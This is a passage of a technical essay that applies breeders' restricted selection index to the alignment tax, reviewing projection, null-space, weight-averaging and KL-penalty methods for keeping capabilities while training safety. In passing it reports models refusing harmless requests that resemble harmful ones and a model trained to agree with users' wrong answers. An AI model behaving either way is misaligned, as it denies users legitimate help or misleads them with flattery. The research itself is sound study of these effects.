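Their experiments did not test the $t^4$ law. They confirmed that safety is especially sensitive to a few directions, then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much of each weight change lay along those directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the harmful ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on it raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its overlap score did not stand out. The score did not work when they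 fine-tuned with LoRA instead.

Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so developers can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training. Some runs also caused no damage, as when training Llama with LoRA on mathematics or on summaries of conversations left its harmfulness at 1.10. None of the runs used preference fine-tuning, but curvature may matter there too, since *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to directions of high curvature.

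Curvature is a serious objection to forecasts of no change, but genetics has a similar problem. In Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad's simulations, nonlinear development made the standard equations fail in about a third of generations. Springer and colleagues consider the necessary curvature calculations too computationally demanding. That is true of the full matrix of second derivatives, but their third condition uses only the product of that matrix and the gradient. A developer could estimate this product by moving the weights slightly along the gradient and recalculating the gradient, which amounts to re-estimating the covariances after one small update.

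### Re-estimating the covariances

Breeders update G as selection proceeds, and a developer could pause training to do the same. The compute required depends on whether G is estimated from samples or from gradients. Repeating the sampling behind Wang and colleagues' forecasts of style takes about 1% of the compute of one of their main runs. By the accounting used earlier, one set of gradients for 52 benchmarks takes about 39% of a run. In Kim and Choi's experiments the starting gradient was out of date after about 16 of 80 updates, so a run might need five sets, which would take nearly twice as much compute as the training itself.

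Testing the half-trained model directly on the same questions shows what has already changed, and takes a third as much compute as calculating the gradients. Re-estimation is therefore worthwhile only for predicting later changes. Those may be small, since the features in Soubki and colleagues' run changed mostly in the first few updates.

Each new estimate gives a forecast for the updates that follow it. A forecast for the next 16 updates can help a developer decide whether to stop the run or change the reward, but not whether to start the run. As the interval shrinks to a single update, the forecast covers less of the future. A calculation that uses the weights or probabilities from the end of the interval, as Kim and Choi's interval-by-interval calculation did, is not a forecast. A fair test would fix the intervals in advance and compare each forecast with one that assumes recent trends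 will continue.

For traits of responses, a forecaster can re-estimate the covariances before training. Weighting each response sampled from the reference model by $e^{\lambda r}$ gives the covariances that the optimal policy would have at selection strength $\lambda$. The forecast becomes unreliable under strong selection.

### Lost abilities and changed defaults

A model's benchmark score can fall without the model losing any ability. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and preference fine-tuning then makes it refuse one question in ten. If it is just as accurate on the rest, its score falls to 63%, though its ability hasn't changed. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may well start refusing harmless ones that resemble them, a problem that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tries to solve. A change in answer format can also lower a score. DROP measures overlap with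 a short reference answer, so a model that begins to reply in full sentences could lose points while giving the right answers. This may explain some of InstructGPT's decline on DROP.

Repeated attempts help to distinguish a changed default from a lost ability. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the probability of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the model still has a 99.9% chance of answering correctly at least once in 64 attempts. If $p$ falls to almost zero, more attempts hardly help.

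Wu and colleagues compared one attempt with many on a range of reasoning tasks. These are the results for two of them:

| Task | Attempts per question | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Training made the model far more reliable at graph colouring, which it could already do. On leg counting, training raised the model's score on a single attempt but reduced the share of questions it could solve at all. Both results would have appeared as improvements on an ordinary benchmark.

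The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. It can also miss an ability if the model consistently refuses to answer. In that case, researchers can count refusals separately, or repeat the test with a prompt that specifies the format and asks for an answer to every question.

The covariance equations still hold, since they apply to whatever trait the researcher measures, but this distinction means that "capability" is often too broad a name for that trait. A forecaster could treat success on one attempt and success on many as two traits, as Falconer did with growth on two diets, and predict each from its own covariance with reward. Measuring success on many attempts takes a lot of compute. Giving a model 256 attempts at each of 1,000 questions would take about two-thirds of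 the compute of one of Wang and colleagues' training runs.

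## Improving preferences while holding capabilities constant

A developer who can predict a side effect should also be able to prevent it, so trying to prevent it tests the prediction. Suppose that training a model to be polite harms arithmetic only because the two abilities share weight changes. An update without the shared component should then not affect arithmetic, and the correlation between the two abilities should determine how much politeness the developer gives up. Breeders worked out the equivalent loss for correlated traits decades ago. If arithmetic still declines, the shared weight changes aren't the only cause.

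### The restricted selection index

Breeders often rank candidates by an index, which is a weighted sum of their traits. In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published the restricted selection index, which makes as much progress as possible in some traits while holding others constant. Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, use a version for two traits. The target trait has a weight of 1, and the restricted trait has a weight of

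$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_G}{V_G},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_G$ is the genetic covariance of the two traits and $V_G$ is the additive variance of the restricted one.

For a maize breeder who wants longer ears and unchanged protein, the weight on protein is $1.2/1 = 1.2$. If the selection gradient on ear length stays at 0.3, the gradient on protein must be 0.36, and the response is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.768 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

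Protein no longer falls, but ears lengthen by 0.768 cm instead of 1.2 cm. The gain is 0.64 times as large, which is $1 - r_A^2$ for a genetic correlation of −0.6.

Part of this reduction occurs because selection on the two traits partly cancels, which weakens selection overall. One measure of its total strength is $\beta^\top G\beta$, the variance in relative fitness that comes from breeding values. It was 0.36 without the restriction and is 0.23 with it. Raising both gradients by a quarter restores the original strength, and ears then lengthen by 0.96 cm. At equal strength, the restriction therefore multiplies the gain in ear length by $\sqrt{1 - r_A^2} = 0.8$.

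Holding protein constant reduces the gain in ear length more in the field, because breeders see trait values and not breeding values. If the breeder keeps the best two-fifths of the plants, as before, but ranks them by the index, ears lengthen by only 0.63 cm. Protein has a low heritability, so plants often rank high on the index merely because they had good growing conditions. Breeding values account for 17% of the variance in the index, compared with 40% for ear length alone.

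With several restricted traits, the factor at equal strength becomes $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the genetic variance in the target trait that the restricted traits' breeding values can predict. Adding a restriction cannot lower $R^2$, so protecting more traits never makes selection on the target more effective.

The restriction also becomes less effective over generations. Mortimer and James simulated ten generations of selection with four genes, two of which affected both traits, and kept the index weight at its starting value. In general, the restricted trait stayed constant only if a single gene affected it. Otherwise its variance and its covariance with the target changed at different rates, so the original weight was soon wrong. Genes with smaller effects would probably slow this process. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Eisen selected mice for weight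 gain while trying to hold their food intake constant. The results matched the forecast for four generations, but then food intake began to change in the same direction as weight gain. Mortimer and James concluded that a long-term restriction may be very difficult to maintain without re-estimating the genetic parameters.

### The same restriction on weight changes

For a language model, the equivalent step is to remove from the reward gradient whatever lies along the gradient of the protected capability:

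$$d = \nabla R - \frac{\nabla c^\top\nabla R}{\|\nabla c\|^2}\,\nabla c.$$

This is an orthogonal projection, so a small step along $d$ does not change the capability to first order. With plain gradient ascent, holding $\beta^\top G\beta$ fixed means keeping the length of the step fixed, so the gain in the preference is again multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. In the earlier two-weight model, politeness had the gradient $(1, 1)$ and arithmetic had $(1, -1.5)$. Their cosine similarity is −0.20, so holding arithmetic constant would reduce the gain in politeness by only 2%.

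The optimiser can still change arithmetic performance after the gradient is projected, because it rescales the change to each weight separately. The projected gradient in this example is $(1.15, 0.77)$. If the optimiser moves the first weight four times as far, as in the earlier example, arithmetic rises by 3.5 percentage points. If it moves the second weight four times as far instead, arithmetic falls by 3.5 points. To hold arithmetic constant, the developer has to project the final weight change, after the optimiser has rescaled it.

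An exact restriction can also prevent improvements. If politeness and arithmetic had a positive covariance, the projection would remove the gain in arithmetic that would otherwise accompany the gain in politeness, and it would make the gain in politeness smaller. A developer who just wants to avoid losses should apply the projection only when the predicted change in the capability is negative.

### A geometric definition of the alignment tax

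*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives the same tradeoff from the geometry of a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. One direction in this space, $v$, represents safety, and others represent capabilities. Alignment shifts the representation by a vector $\delta$, and the KL penalty limits its length to $B$. The gain in safety is the component of $\delta$ along $v$, and the change in each capability is the component along that capability's direction.

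Young defines the tax rate as

$$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2,$$

where $P_C$ projects onto the space that the capability directions span. If the safety direction has length 1, $\tau$ is the share of its squared length that lies in that space. For a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, $\tau$ is $\cos^2\alpha$. The largest possible safety gain for a given capability change $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

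Setting $\Delta_C$ to zero holds the capability constant and leaves an available safety gain of $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. If $\cos\alpha$ equals the maize correlation of −0.6, the gain is $0.8B$, the same reduction that the breeder faced at equal strength.

But $\tau$ is a square, so it hides whether safety and capability rise together or trade off. The table compares four cases with $B = 1$:

| cos α | τ | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Safety gain with capability held constant |
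|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.36 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

$\tau$ measures how much safety gain is given up by holding a capability constant, but predicting which capabilities will decline without that restriction requires the signed cosine. Young claims that any safety gain requires a capability loss when $\tau = 1$. This is true when the cosine is −1, but $\tau$ is also 1 when the cosine is +1, and the frontier equation then gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young still calls this case an unavoidable trade-off, although the equation keeps the sign and Young uses it to derive a condition for a negative tax.

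Young argues that when two safety goals affect a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability constant improves the trade-off between the goals. The trade-off improves only because the equations measure each goal's gain relative to the largest gain achievable under this restriction. Every shift that satisfies the restriction was already available without it, so the restriction can't make a larger combined gain possible.

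Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d).$$

The term $\tau_0$ comes from overlap between the tasks. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, may both depend on modelling what the reader believes. The remainder $R(d)$ arises because a model with $d$ dimensions represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little. If the directions of $m$ unrelated capabilities are random, $R(d)$ is about $m/d$. With 100 such capabilities, $R(d)$ would be 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in one with 8,192. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to $d$, $R(d)$ doesn't shrink.

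Young reports no experiment but proposes, as future work, measuring $\tau$ for each task across a family of models of different sizes. The paper shows that several earlier findings fit the geometry, but Young does not count them as evidence, since many other theoretical models would fit them too. *CapTrack*'s finding that size had no consistent effect is not conclusive either, because *CapTrack* measured losses, which depend on how far each model moved as well as on the angles.

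### Projecting the updates

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested a method very close to the restricted index. They calculate gradients on small sets of general data, such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and remove from each safety gradient the part that lies in the space the general gradients span. They recalculate the general gradients every few steps, which is the re-estimation that Mortimer and James recommended. They argue that replaying old data or adding a KL penalty shrinks the update or keeps the policy close to the original, but doesn't remove the conflicting directions.

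Sun and colleagues applied the projection method to supervised safety training followed by DPO. The average performance gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for a Llama model. These results are encouraging for the covariance account because the projection targets first-order effects. But the average includes safety tests, so it doesn't show how much capability the projection preserved. Sun and colleagues also say that interfering gradients are only one source of the alignment tax.

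Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter restriction, which they call NSPO. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying an input vector by a matrix of weights. They ran 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and recorded the inputs to each matrix, which form the columns of a matrix $K$. They then allowed only weight changes $\Delta$ for which

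$$\Delta K \approx 0.$$

If this product is exactly zero at every layer, the model's outputs on those prompts do not change, however large the update is. The restriction therefore also prevents losses from curvature, which a first-order projection does not prevent. In practice, Niu and colleagues treat directions that the prompts barely use as unused, so the protection is approximate. It also offers no guarantee for prompts that use other directions.

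They trained the models with GRPO on prompts from a safety dataset, using a safety classifier's judgement as the reward. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and training | Harmful responses (SORRY-Bench) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 34.2 | 63.8 | 96.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama, DPO on safety labels | 14.8 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 62.6 |
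| Llama, NSPO | 16.8 | 63.6 | 93.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen, before training | 41.9 | 71.7 | 94.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen, DPO on safety labels | 40.9 | 71.4 | 94.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen, NSPO | 19.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

NSPO roughly halved the harmful responses of both models and left most other scores almost unchanged. The mathematics prompts behind $K$ came from GSM8K, so the design partly protected the GSM8K score, but MMLU was not among the sources and its score also changed little. The largest loss was Llama's 2.9-point drop on AlpacaEval, though Niu and colleagues give the largest drop as 2.67% in their summary.

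GRPO without a KL penalty is a better comparison for NSPO than DPO is, because it is NSPO without the projection, whereas DPO is also a different algorithm. It also made the models much safer, but their general abilities declined considerably. Adding the usual KL penalty protected those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. This is the best evidence here that the direction of an update matters, not only its size. Niu and colleagues also report that NSPO moved Qwen's weights further than either version of GRPO did, but they judged this from t-SNE plots, which do not preserve distances reliably, so the observation adds little evidence.

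Increasing the number of general prompts used to build $K$ from 500 to 2,000 preserved general abilities better but made the models less safe. This also fits the theory, since adding restricted traits slows a breeder's progress. However, nobody compared the size of the loss in safety with $\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Young interprets the small capability losses under NSPO as a sign that $\tau$ is small, but in Young's own equations a projected update causes no capability loss whatever $\tau$ is. The amount of safety lost through projection would be the evidence about $\tau$.

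NSPO's success supports the idea that shared weights transmit the losses, but it does not show that covariance caused them. NSPO would also block the general losses that occur when a capability starts near a peak.

Some projections work no better than shrinking the update. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. They then tested whether they could filter out the harm by removing the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of the model's earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the alignment directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

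Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such projections control the size of a behavioural change but not its kind. This is evidence against a separate safety region in the weights, but the covariance account does not require one. Under that account, the direction to project out is the gradient of a particular capability, whereas the main directions of an earlier update may affect almost everything the model does. Their random control would still be useful in studies of NSPO. If removing an equal number of random directions protected mathematics just as well, the choice of directions would not matter.

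### Averaging the old and new weights

An older and simpler method blends the weights from before and after preference fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared weight averaging with stopping early, penalising weight changes, LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. They used a three-billion-parameter model and a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Every method reduced both the alignment tax and the reward, but averaging gave the best compromise in nearly all cases. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as preference data. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which keeps a fifth of the weight change.

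Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones shrinks every weight change by the same factor, so it doesn't remove the component that a capability shares with the reward. If both effects were proportional to the size of the update, keeping a fifth of it would leave a fifth of the reward gain and a fifth of the capability loss, so the trade-off would not improve. But a capability loss caused by curvature grows with the square of the update's size, so it would shrink to a twenty-fifth. The success of averaging therefore fits the account in which capabilities start near a peak, and it is mostly evidence that smaller updates do less harm.

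Two details suggest more than a first-order effect. During training, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. This would happen if a positive covariance produced an early gain and a loss from curvature later overtook it. The effect of averaging also depended on which layers were averaged. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the language tasks, which uniformly shrinking a first-order effect could not do.

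Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that chooses a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the model. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and some of them may be chance. But if removing part of the model's update improves all three scores, the update was probably too large.

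### A KL penalty on the protected prompts

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for the reverse problem, preserving alignment while training a model on a narrow task. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, using about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. In another, they trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer. The model became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine.

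The methods included mixing the good examples into the training data, holding internal representations constant, two variants of LoRA and gradient projection. All of them traded task performance against alignment. The best method was a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original outputs on the good examples. Repeated runs of the medical experiment gave similar results, but the confidence intervals in the mathematics experiment were wide.

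It would be easy to conclude that a small update is all that matters. However, Azarbal and colleagues calculated the penalty on the examples they wanted to protect, whereas RLHF calculates it on the training prompts. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, their penalty is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_A\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F_A$ is the Fisher information on the protected examples. Weight changes that do not affect the model's outputs on those examples cost nothing, however large they are. The penalty is thus a softer version of NSPO's restriction, and its success is also evidence that direction matters. The choice of prompts may explain why the KL penalty did so badly in Niu and colleagues' experiment. There it applied to the safety prompts, on which the model's responses had to change.

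The weak result for gradient projection is evidence against relying on first-order covariances alone. Projection restricts only the current step, so it never reverses damage from earlier steps, whereas a KL penalty pulls the outputs back more strongly the further they drift. Azarbal and colleagues also projected the gradients before passing them to the optimiser, and the optimiser could have undone some of the protection.

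Protection also depended on which examples the researchers chose. When the examples corrected users about capital cities, the model still agreed with wrong answers to the kind of mathematics problem it had trained on. Only examples with that same kind of problem stopped it from doing so. Similarly, a breeder must include a trait in the selection index to hold it constant.

### Separating direction from size

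A fair comparison would measure each method's capability loss at the same gain in reward. Otherwise a method that barely changes the model would look safe. In the earlier example, politeness training lowered the arithmetic score by 3 points, 1 from covariance and 2 from a general loss. Projecting the arithmetic gradient out of the update would reduce the loss to about 2 points and, if the reward and arithmetic gradients are nearly orthogonal, keep almost all of the reward gain. Halving the update would halve the covariance effect and quarter the general loss, which reduces the total loss to 1 point but keeps only about half the reward gain.

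Researchers could train one reference model on one reward with four methods: ordinary training, weight averaging, projection off the capability gradients, and projection off the same number of random directions. They would vary the strength of each method and plot capability against reward. If covariance causes most of the capability loss, projecting off the capability gradients should clearly beat the random projection, while reducing the reward gain by a factor close to $\sqrt{1-\tau}$. If general losses cause most of it, the two projections should give similar results, and averaging should do better than either.
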